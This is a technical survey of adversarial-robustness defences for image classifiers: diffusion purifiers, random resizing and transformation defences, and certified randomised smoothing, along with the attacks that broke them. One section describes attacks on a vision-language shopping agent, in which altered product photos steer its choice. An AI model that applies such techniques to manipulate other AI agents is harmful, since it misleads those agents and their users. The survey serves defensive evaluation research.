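| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

The realistic version is more robust, and its higher clean accuracy explains only part of the gain. After 400 attack steps at 4/255, it keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, while the other version keeps 17%. Both versions take about the same amount of computation to attack, so computation can't explain this difference.

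But much of the apparent robustness in the ten-step test disappeared when the attack ran longer. Räber and colleagues used ten steps for most of their experiments, including a comparison at 4/255 in which CRDR scored 35.9%, DiffPure 38.7% and Lee and Kim's purifier 42.2%. CRDR's accuracy nearly halves with 400 steps, so 35.9% is much too high an estimate of its robustness. At 8/255, the longer attack reduces its accuracy to almost zero.

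They argue that realism does not work by masking gradients, because the loss around attacked images was no more jagged with high realism than with low realism. But both loss surfaces were about six times as uneven as the bare classifier's, so some masking is likely in both. When Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of 11 leading adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, it lowered the accuracy of every one, both with and without an attack.

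One of their experiments shows how a long chain can mask gradients while adding almost no protection. They compressed each picture with JPEG 50 times and attacked at 8/255. Accuracy was 67.9% when the attacker differentiated through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when the attacker used the gradient of just one. With a single round of JPEG, accuracy was 5.5%. The same masking may explain some of the success of Lee and Kim's surrogate.

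For diffusion purifiers, the amount of computation an attack needs matters more. Räber and colleagues needed two A100 graphics processors for two days to attack 64 pictures, or 16 pictures per processor per day. CRDR processes 100 pictures in 1.5 seconds on an RTX 3090, while Lee and Kim's purifier takes over an hour. Räber and colleagues did not attack diffusion-based compression, which produces the most realistic pictures, because it would have needed too much computation.

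### Purifiers in front of a web-browsing agent

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests purifiers on whole web pages. An agent using Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both pictures and text, looks at a shop page and chooses one of five products. The attacker alters the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255, enough for a person to see, to make the agent choose that product.

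Each purifier ran on overlapping tiles at the page's original resolution, because shrinking the page to the diffusion model's input size destroys small text. The main purifiers were a four-step version of DC and a plain purifier with a fixed noise level of 0.2. The comparison methods were JPEG compression and random noise.

The attacker who knew the defence ran 60 steps of PGD, averaged over two random draws at each step, and used checkpointing to compute exact gradients through every denoising step. For JPEG compression, the attacker needed BPDA, which approximates the gradient. Lin and colleagues counted a page as broken if either this attack or an earlier one, by an attacker who did not know the defence, succeeded.

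| Defence | Pages | Unaware attacker | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, four steps | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC with more noise outside the attention area | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The diffusion purifiers look far better than JPEG here, but checks on the attack suggest that some of these figures are too high. Lin and colleagues extended the attack from 60 steps to 180 on 20 pages and added a restart with Auto-PGD. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for DC and by 15 points for the purifier with a fixed noise level, so the original attack on the fixed-level purifier had not converged. Accuracy in this check was much higher than in the table, at 95% for DC after the longer attack, possibly because the check scored fewer perturbations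 per page.

They also raised the perturbation budget on ten pages to look for gradient masking. When the budget rose from 8/255 to 24/255, DC's accuracy rose from 70% to 75%, and the fixed-level purifier's fell only from 80% to 75%. At 128/255, the two defences scored 30% and 35%. Tripling the budget should help an attacker, so the small change in accuracy between 8/255 and 24/255 resembles one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, though ten pages are too few to be sure.

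The number of random draws mattered less. Using eight draws per step instead of two left the fixed-level purifier's accuracy unchanged and lowered DC's by 2.5 points. Lin and colleagues describe the figures for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds.

The clean accuracy they measured with a random purifier also depended on how they scored it. On questions about text in photographs, the four-step DC purifier lowered clean accuracy by 10.8 points when they averaged the scores of four separate copies, and by 4.0 points when they took a vote over 20 copies.

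### Cost and unfamiliar attacks

Defenders can still point out that these attacks take a lot of computation. A purifier that limits an attacker to 16 images a day may be useful against someone with little time or money. Räber and colleagues answer that "simply making gradients difficult to compute does not equate to genuine robustness".

Attacks also need less compute than they used to. Wang and colleagues' surrogate attack took 2.3 minutes per picture, about the time an H100 needs to purify 33 pictures with DiffPure. The attacker runs it once for each adversarial image, while the defender has to purify every picture that arrives. Faster purifiers don't restore the defender's advantage. Lin and colleagues' four-step version of DC takes about a second per page, compared with 46 seconds for the original 200 steps, but it is also short enough for an attacker to backpropagate through with checkpointing.

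The better argument for purification is that it doesn't depend on knowing the attack in advance. In Nie and colleagues' tests, DiffPure scored at least 50 points higher than a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations when the attack had an ℓ2 budget or warped the image. These attacks used the same adjoint gradients that led to DiffPure's overstated ℓ∞ accuracy, so its scores here are probably too high as well. But it would still be well ahead on either test if its score were 30 points lower.

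Lee and Kim's results offer some support for this. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure's accuracy was 79.5% under their strongest attack, about the same as the 78.6% Nie and colleagues had reported. The surrogate gradients that sharply cut its ℓ∞ accuracy made no difference at this ℓ2 budget. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm more than three times that budget, so DiffPure may simply be more robust to shorter perturbations.

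Du and colleagues found that a diffusion model can also protect a classifier on pictures from a dataset the diffusion model was not trained on, but only to the extent that the two datasets are similar. A purifier therefore needs a good model of the pictures it will receive, even though it may need no knowledge of the attack.

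## Random transformations at test time

Diffusion purifiers are random because they add noise before removing it. Other defences randomly resize, shift or distort the image on every run, so the attacker can't know in advance which version the classifier will receive. These defences need no generative model and add little computation.

### Resizing and padding at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random operations in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. For a network that takes pictures 299 pixels wide, the method works as follows:

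1. Draw a whole number r between 299 and 330, and resize the image to r × r pixels.
2. Place the result at a random position in a black frame of 331 × 331 pixels.
3. Classify the framed picture with the original network, without retraining it.

An image of width r fits into the frame in (331 − r + 1)² positions, which gives 1,089 positions for r = 299 and four for r = 330. In total, there are 12,528 combinations of size and position. The image grows by at most about 10% and moves by at most 32 pixels. Xie and colleagues kept the range narrow because larger changes would lower accuracy on clean images.

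They tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of their networks already classified correctly, so clean accuracy without the defence was 100%. With the defence it fell to between 97.3% and 99.3%. Random changes to brightness, saturation, hue or contrast lowered it less but gave less protection. Under DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, Inception-v3 was 79.4% accurate with random brightness and 98.3% accurate with random resizing and padding.

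### Three attackers with different knowledge

Xie and colleagues considered three attackers. An unaware attacker computes the perturbation on the original network. A single-pattern attacker knows about the defence and computes the perturbation for one fixed pattern, with the image at its original size in the centre of the frame. An ensemble-pattern attacker looks for one perturbation that works for 21 patterns, which combine five sizes with placement in the centre or one of the corners. Because this last attack required heavy computation, they ran it on only 500 of the images.

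The table shows the results for Inception-v3. The one-step budgets are on the 0 to 255 colour scale.

| Attack | No defence | Unaware attacker | Attack on one pattern | Attack on 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, ε = 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| One step, ε = 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

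When an attacker uses Carlini and Wagner's method without knowing about the defence, the defence raises accuracy from 0% to 96.9%. Xie and colleagues explain that iterative attacks fit their perturbations closely to one network, so the perturbations stop working when the input shifts slightly.

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest perturbation that works, so they were also an easy test of Luo and colleagues' crops. The one-step attack uses its whole perturbation budget, and the crops helped much less against it. None of the three attacks takes many steps with a fixed budget, as PGD does, so the most informative test is missing.

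Xie and colleagues also combined the defence with ensemble adversarial training, in which the network trains on perturbations computed on several networks, and entered it in a public competition at the 2017 NIPS conference. For the entry, they narrowed the range of sizes, averaged the predictions over 30 patterns and flipped each copy with a probability of one half. It classified 92.4% of the adversarial images correctly and came second of 107, while ensemble adversarial training alone scored 77.3% and came 56th. Every entry faced the same 156 attacks, so the score measures resistance to attacks that were not designed to beat this defence.

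### Why a sample of the patterns is enough

Xie and colleagues recognised that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns. They called this "computationally impossible" because trying to fool the classifier under so many patterns at once would take extremely long and might not converge.

An attacker doesn't have to try every pattern. EOT draws a few at random for each step and averages their gradients. The error in that average depends on how many patterns the attacker draws and how much their gradients differ, but hardly at all on how many patterns exist, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city.

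Xie and colleagues' results suggest that the gradients for different patterns have a lot in common. When they computed one-step perturbations at ε = 10 for the 21 chosen patterns, accuracy was 30.4% on those patterns and 32.8% on patterns drawn at random, so the perturbations worked almost as well on patterns the attacker had not considered. The one-step attack left the undefended network with nearly the same accuracy, 33.0%, though that figure comes from all 5,000 images. The randomness was therefore adding almost no protection, and the remaining accuracy came from the weakness of a one-step attack.

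In another experiment they limited the defence to four patterns by placing a 330-pixel image at one of four positions in the 331-pixel frame. They aimed the attack at three of the patterns and tested it on the fourth. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, Inception-v3's accuracy was 0.8% on the three targeted patterns and 70.2% on the fourth, which they took as evidence that even a one-pixel shift helps. With the one-step attack at ε = 10, however, accuracy was 34.5% on the targeted patterns and 38.8% on the fourth. The one-step attack's fixed-budget perturbations remained mostly effective after the shift, so Carlini and Wagner's probably failed to carry over because that attack keeps them as small as possible.

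In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues re-tested the defence. They concluded that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns, so they used EOT with new random patterns instead. Their budget was ε = 0.031, smaller than the 10/255 (0.039) of the strongest one-step attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs. Every attack produced the chosen wrong label, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. They tested random resizing and padding alone, without the adversarial training used in the competition entry.

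In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether the attack had needed averaging. The original evaluation had averaged gradients over 30 patterns at each of 1,000 steps. This took 30,000 gradients, more than twice the total of 12,528 patterns. They re-ran the official attack code with one random pattern per step, and after 200 steps it succeeded on every image, having used at most 200 patterns, or less than 2% of the total.

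They explain that an iterative attack already averages over patterns, because each small step adds to the previous ones. They found the same with a defence that rotates the image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 8/255, attacks using ten steps with five rotations per step and fifty steps with one rotation per step both had a 100% success rate.

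Averaging gradients over several random draws at each step did help when the defence was more random. Against a defence that added strong Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5), a targeted attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw per step. Both attacks computed 1,000 gradients. EOT is therefore still the safer test, but a well-tuned PGD would have defeated many defences that seemed to require EOT.

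### Compression, reconstruction and quilting

Guo and colleagues, whose random crops appeared earlier, tested four other transformations on ImageNet. Two are simple and involve no randomness: reducing each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight possible levels, and JPEG compression at quality 75. The other two rebuild the image and can be random:

- **Total variance minimisation** drops each pixel value with a probability of one half. It then searches for an image that matches the remaining values while keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels small. Small isolated changes, including most of a perturbation, raise these differences, so the search tends to remove them.
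- **Image quilting** covers the picture with patches of 5 × 5 pixels from a library of a million patches, all cut from clean training images. For each position it finds the ten library patches most similar to the original and picks one at random. It then cuts the overlapping patches along the least visible seams. The result contains only pixels from clean images.

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong defence should be random and have no usable gradient. Quilting and total variance minimisation meet both conditions, unlike adversarial training, which meets neither.

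The size of a perturbation here is its ℓ2 length divided by the ℓ2 length of the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 30% to 40% of images correctly when the perturbations were computed on that network and the images then went through total variance minimisation or quilting. Networks trained on transformed images did much better. With an Inception-v4 network, a combination of cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting reached about 71% under all four attacks at a perturbation size of 0.06, compared with 75.1% on clean images. The attacker in this test knew neither the transformations nor the retrained network.

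In a harder test, the attacker had the retrained network's weights but still did not know about the transformations. The table shows accuracy at the same perturbation size of 0.06.

| Attack | Random crops | Total variance minimisation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| One step | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Ten steps | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
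| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

Access to the retrained weights made the attacks much more effective. Quilting, the most effective single transformation against strong attacks on the ordinary network, scored only 30% to 40% against these attacks. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with adversarial training is uneven. The attacker could target the adversarially trained network exactly as it would run, but did not know about the transformations used in the other defence. The adversarially trained network had seen only one-step perturbations in training, so its failure under iterative attacks resembles what Mądry and colleagues saw with one-step training.

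Athalye and colleagues bypassed all five transformations. They used expectation over transformation (EOT) for the crops, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) with the identity function for bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both techniques together for total variance minimisation and image quilting. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence, and every attack produced the label the attacker chose.

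Their paper is inconsistent about the budget. Its summary table lists an average (root-mean-square) change of 0.005 per colour value, while the text gives 0.05 and also describes the budget as 0.01 on Guo and colleagues' scale. The 0.005 is probably correct, because it is about 1% of a typical colour value of 0.5, which matches the 0.01. In that case the attack needed an average change of little more than 1/255 per value, a sixth the size of the perturbations in the table above.

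Athalye and colleagues add that the defence may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works, for example which patches are in the library. But the defence would then depend on keeping those details secret, and Guo and colleagues had set out to build defences that would hold even if the attacker had information about them.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

After these results, some researchers tried to make the defence more random. In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies a random selection from a large set of transformations, including noise, cropping and JPEG compression, in random order and with random settings. They reported that its accuracy under attack on ImageNet was 24 times that of adversarial training, so the adversarially trained network must have scored about 4% or less.

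Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful gradient, so Raff and colleagues attacked the defence with a version of BPDA. They trained a small network to approximate each transformation and used those networks' gradients on the backward pass.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested how well this works. They built their own version of BaRT with help on the details from its designers, who could not release their code or trained networks. They attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40 steps of PGD with EOT at ε = 16/255, and also tested a version that used only transformations with exact gradients.

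| Gradient used by the attack | Nearly all of BaRT's transformations | Only those with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks, as in BaRT's own evaluation | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients, with imitations only where necessary | 25.2% | 26.1% |

In the version where every transformation has an exact gradient, the imitation networks made the defence appear 39 points more accurate than it was, and they were even worse than the identity function.

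Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each imitation network can move information by at most 11 pixels, but a crop moves pixels much further in an image 224 pixels wide. The networks had trained on ordinary images but received images that other transformations had already altered. The gradient also passes through several networks in a row, so one bad imitation can spoil the result.

These figures do not show how accurate the original BaRT would be on ImageNet, because the network, the dataset and possibly the settings differ. The budget is also twice the usual 8/255. But the comparison between gradients is fair because only the attack changes, and this comparison undermines the original evaluation.

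### When averaging gradients is not enough

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defence of this kind. They started from 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and used an automated search to choose how often and how strongly to apply each one. For each image, the system classifies several transformed copies and averages the probabilities.

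PGD with EOT, the standard test, left 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette, and AutoAttack left 85.5%. The defence appeared to work. Sitawarin and colleagues suspected that the attack's gradients still varied too much from step to step. In their analysis, which assumes a smooth and well-behaved loss, the error after T steps is proportional to

1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures how much the gradient varies between random draws. When σ is large, the second term dominates, and the attacker needs four times as many steps to halve it. They made three changes to reduce the variation or its effect:

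- Standard EOT computes the loss separately for each transformed copy and then averages. The new attack averages the raw scores first, as the defence does with its probabilities, and then raises the highest wrong score relative to the correct one.
- In a ResNet, signals pass through blocks of layers and also through shortcuts around them. The attack halves the gradient that comes through the blocks, because the gradient through the shortcuts varies less from one transformation to another.
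- Each step combines several running averages of earlier gradients, some with a longer memory than others.

Accuracy on Imagenette fell to 6.3% with all three changes, 23% with only the running averages, and 51% with only the first two changes.

| Attack | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
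| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

AutoAttack did badly partly because it stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which against a random defence may be due to an unlucky draw. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as broken if it was ever misclassified during the attack, accuracy was still 77.3%. The averaged attacks that people usually consider sufficient can therefore overstate a random defence's accuracy by more than 60 points, which also casts some doubt on favourable results for newer random defences.

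On CIFAR-10 the defence kept 29.9% accuracy under the best attack, so it may be somewhat robust on this dataset. But its clean accuracy is 14 points below that of an ordinary network, and adversarial training gives more robustness for a similar loss of clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' version reached 81.9% on clean images and 45.3% under attack.

Sitawarin and colleagues also tried training their defence on adversarial images from 50 steps of the new attack. This raised accuracy under attack to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette, where adversarial training without random transformations reached 37.1%. The new attack takes more than a thousand steps to level off, so 50 steps probably produced weak training examples. Training with a thousand steps for each batch would take far too much computation.

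### A classifier that tolerates the transformations

A random transformation interferes with an attack only if the classifier responds differently to different draws of the transformation. This variation also causes mistakes on clean images, so designers train the classifier on transformed images until it gives the same answer for nearly all of them. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. If the classifier gives the same answer for every draw, adding the transformation doesn't change its answers, so the same adversarial images still work.

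They prove this in a simple case where each "image" is a single number x. The two classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 and +1, and the best classifier checks whether x is positive. The attacker may move x by up to ε. The defence adds a random number with mean 1, which shifts inputs to the right on average and spreads them out.

If the random number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker's ε is 0.5, their formulas give the following results. The last column uses Gao and colleagues' measure, which counts only inputs the system classified correctly before the attack.

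| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defence, original classifier | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defence, classifier retrained on the shifted inputs | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1, which cancels the average shift, and voting then cancels the remaining randomness. As clean accuracy recovers, the share of correct answers that survive the attack falls back to its original level. Their theorem states that in this setting, robustness measured this way always falls as the classifier becomes more tolerant of the random draws.

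The defence looks useful in the last column only because it makes many mistakes on clean inputs. Over all inputs, it is less accurate than the undefended classifier at every stage except the last, where the two are equal. This is a good reason to check whether a paper's accuracy under attack includes images misclassified before the attack.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the same effect on real photographs by applying up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette images. They attacked a ResNet-34 at ε = 8/255, taking a majority vote over 500 predictions. Before retraining, the transformations made the attack harder but also lowered clean accuracy. After retraining, clean accuracy was above 90% and the attack succeeded on nearly every image, though Gaussian noise still gave some protection. They tested only part of BaRT because training with all of it would have needed too much computation.

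The trade-off also helps explain the earlier results. Xie and colleagues' defence reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.7 points without any retraining, so their networks already tolerated small changes of size and position. This tolerance was the defence's main practical attraction and probably also why it failed so completely. Guo and colleagues' retraining made their defences much more effective against attackers who did not know about the transformations, but it also made the networks more tolerant of those transformations.

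A defence could escape the trade-off if its randomness affected adversarial images but not clean ones. Gao and colleagues suggest splitting a task into independent parts, each sufficient to give the right answer, and choosing among them at random. An attacker would then have to fool every part with one perturbation. They mention speech recognition, where different frequency bands can each carry enough information to recognise a word. The earlier linear example likewise required the transformations to be unrelated.

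### Averaging over many draws

A defender who averages predictions to recover clean accuracy also makes the system more predictable. *Stochastic Security* (2020) states this formally. If T(x) is a randomly transformed image and f gives the classifier's raw scores, the defence approximates

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

F is deterministic, because the average over every possible draw is a fixed number for each image. Users see randomness only because F is estimated from a limited number of draws. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators use enough draws to estimate F accurately before they count an attack as successful, and notes that the usual number is only about 10 to 30.

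With many random draws, the defended system behaves like an ordinary classifier, and the attacker's only remaining difficulty is the computation needed to estimate its gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked several randomised defences and similarly concluded that adding randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason to use it.

### Attackers who can try again

An attacker can resubmit the same image until a randomised defence misclassifies it, and needs only the label returned each time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this advantage the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

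As with random purifiers, an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier makes a mistake. If the classifier labels the image correctly with probability p on each try, it is correct on all N tries with probability pᴺ. Lucas and colleagues compare this with a system that draws its random numbers once and reuses them for every image. The two systems are equally accurate on average on a single try, but the second always gives the same answer for the same image, so resubmitting it doesn't help the attacker.

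If a randomised classifier has an 80% chance of being right on every image, it will get only about 11% of images right ten times in a row. A fixed classifier with 80% accuracy is right on the same 80% of images every time, so repeated tries don't lower its accuracy.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. As the attacker got more tries, the version with random noise became less accurate than the version with fixed noise. This happened even with votes over 100 copies, the number used in the original method, although larger votes vary less and so give the attacker fewer chances.

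They then attacked random and fixed versions of three defences with PGD. The two versions of smoothing were about equally accurate when the vote included at least five copies, and a purifier built on an energy-based model was nearly as accurate with fixed noise as with random noise. They conclude that the robustness of these defences does not come from randomness.

Lucas and colleagues' results for DiffPure are harder to interpret. With the same noise on every run, DiffPure scored 67% under AutoAttack's version of PGD, compared with 88% for the original, which draws new noise each time. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched the original. They take this to mean that most of the robustness comes from the denoising rather than the randomness. But stronger attacks later reduced DiffPure to about 46%, so the 88% was mostly due to the attack failing. The attack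 probably improved with fixed noise because each gradient then applied to the next run as well. The 21-point gap is better read as a measure of how much the randomness misled the attack.

Fixing the random draw in a transformation like Xie and colleagues' lets an attacker who learns the pattern target it directly. In their single-pattern test, Inception-v3's accuracy on the targeted pattern was 1.1% under both DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. A fixed draw protects the system from repeated submissions only as far as the underlying classifier is robust. But it makes the defence much easier to test, which is one of Lucas and colleagues' main reasons for recommending it.

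Retries do not explain the 2018 results, since Athalye and colleagues' attack on random resizing had to succeed ten times out of ten.

### Attackers who can only query the system

Random transformations have a better case against black-box attackers who, as in Square Attack, try random changes and keep those that raise the loss. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the effect of a random transformation D on this kind of attack as

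observed loss at x = true loss at D(x)

When the attacker compares two observed losses, the difference may come from the random transformation rather than from the change to the image.

For example, suppose a useful change to the image raises the loss by 0.01, while the random transformation makes the observed loss vary by about 0.1 between queries. The attacker can average repeated queries, but needs 200 for each version of the image just to reduce the noise in the comparison to 0.01. An attack that would have taken a thousand comparisons then takes hundreds of thousands of queries. This may stop an attacker if the system charges for queries or limits them.

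Gao and colleagues agree that random preprocessing makes attacks harder for someone who can make few queries and knows little about the transformations. They add that an attacker may be able to infer the transformations from the system's outputs and then average over them on a local copy, unless the defender keeps changing the set of transformations. Attackers who can already guess the transformations, as with simple resizing and padding, could skip the inference and use a substitute network.

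Random transformations can also harm ordinary users by changing the label of a clean image. *Dashed Line Defense* contrasts this with defences that alter only the scores reported after classification. These preserve the predicted label, and so clean accuracy, while still misleading an attacker who relies on the scores. Altering the scores does nothing against a white-box attacker, but random resizing and padding did not stop one either. For a service concerned only with query attacks, altering the scores seems less harmful to ordinary users.

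## Random noise with a mathematical guarantee

Random resizing and padding failed because nothing limited how much a small perturbation could change the classifier's answers across the random draws. Gaussian noise does impose a limit, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculated it exactly.

Their method, randomised smoothing, starts from any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, asks f for a label, and returns the label that f gives most often over all possible noise:

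g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + noise) = c )

In practice, the defender classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The votes also give a certified radius for that image, an ℓ2 distance within which no perturbation can change g's prediction, even if the attacker knows f and σ.

### The radius and why it holds

Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common label under the noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The certified radius is

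R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two classes, A and B. Suppose we know only that f outputs A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. An attacker adds δ to x, which shifts every noisy copy by δ. To be safe, we assume that f is the function consistent with p_A that outputs A as rarely as possible on the noisy copies of x + δ.

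That worst f answers B for the noisy images that point most strongly to x + δ as their source, and A for all the rest, with the line drawn so that A's share around x is exactly p_A. How strongly a noisy image points to x + δ rather than x depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ, so the worst f divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from x, on the side of x + δ. Moving to x + δ uses up ‖δ‖/σ of these, which leaves

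P(A) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula for R with p_B = 1 − p_A. In the example, the worst-case classifier's P(A) falls from 99% to 91% under a perturbation of length 0.5, to 63% at length 1, and to 50% at length 1.16. For the real f, P(A) is at least as high.

This argument works because the two clouds overlap. Any noisy picture that can arise from x can also arise from x + δ, with a probability we can calculate. Random resizing turns x into one of 12,528 pictures and x + δ into one of another 12,528, and the two sets usually have no picture in common. The classifier's answers on the first set therefore put no limit on its answers on the second.

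The guarantee also doesn't depend on how well anyone attacks the system, so obfuscated gradients cannot inflate it. But it only covers whether g's answer changes, so g can be certifiably robust on an image it misclassifies.

Lécuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for Gaussian noise using ideas from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without revealing individuals' data. Li and colleagues then improved it, but both guarantees gave smaller radii than necessary. Cohen and colleagues proved that their own radius cannot be improved without knowing more about f than p_A and p_B, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer.

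### Estimating the probabilities from a sample

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. They then classify 100,000 new copies and compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. Reusing the first batch could make the label look more probable than it is, because the label may have won that batch partly by luck. For p_B they use 1 minus the lower bound.

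*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this shortcut certifies nothing when p_A is below one half. With 1,000 classes, the most likely class may well get less than half the votes. If p_A were 0.45 and p_B 0.05, the full formula would still give a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5.

The number of draws limits the radius even when every one of them agrees. If all n noisy copies get the same label, the 99.9% lower bound on p_A is 0.001 to the power 1/n. At σ = 0.5 this gives:

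| Draws, all agreeing | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

A thousand times more computation increases the largest possible radius by a factor of about 2.5. A defender who wants a larger radius therefore has to use more noise, which makes the image harder to recognise.

Classifying an image without certifying it needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was 65% accurate. The classifier abstains if the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which may not change the true majority but can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains.

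### Denoising before classification

The formula works for any f, but the radius is large only if f classifies noisy images correctly, which ordinary networks do not. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, so each noise level requires training a new classifier.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoising network in front of a fixed classifier. The theorem applies unchanged, with the denoiser and classifier together serving as f. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, whose distribution the defender chose, because the theorem accounts for the adversarial perturbation. Earlier purifiers had to remove the perturbation itself, which the attacker designed and could hide anywhere.

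They trained the denoiser to preserve the classifier's label, either alongside the pixels or instead of them. With an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share of images that were correctly labelled and certified at a radius of 0.5 rose from 4% to 33%. The share was 31% when the defender could not see the classifier's weights and trained the denoiser on stand-in networks. They used this second version to protect commercial image classifiers offered by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

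Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replace the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. They choose the diffusion time t at which the model's noise level matches σ, that is, where (1 − ᾱ(t))/ᾱ(t) = σ². They then multiply the noisy image by √ᾱ(t), run the network once to predict the clean image, and classify the result.

Running the network once takes far less computation than the usual chain of small steps, and it was also more accurate. The full chain produces sharper pictures, but the detail is invented, and at high noise the picture may show an object of another class. A single step produces a blurry picture that is mostly faithful to the original. A newer sampler that adds no fresh noise did better still. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64% to 73%, but it needed 35 passes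 through the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

The diffusion model also outperformed a denoiser trained only for the noise level being tested. Carlini and colleagues trained one model only on noise of σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise levels. At σ = 0.5, a classifier scored 60.1% on images denoised by the first and 72.3% on images denoised by the second.

DiffPure also starts by adding Gaussian noise and denoising, but its designers measured its accuracy under attack and did not prove a certified radius. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the base classifier f to be random, so it would cover a majority vote over many DiffPure runs, but the radius would be small. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, DiffPure's noise on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of about 0.17. An image that it labelled correctly 99% of the time would have a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.40, while an ℓ∞ budget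 of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74.

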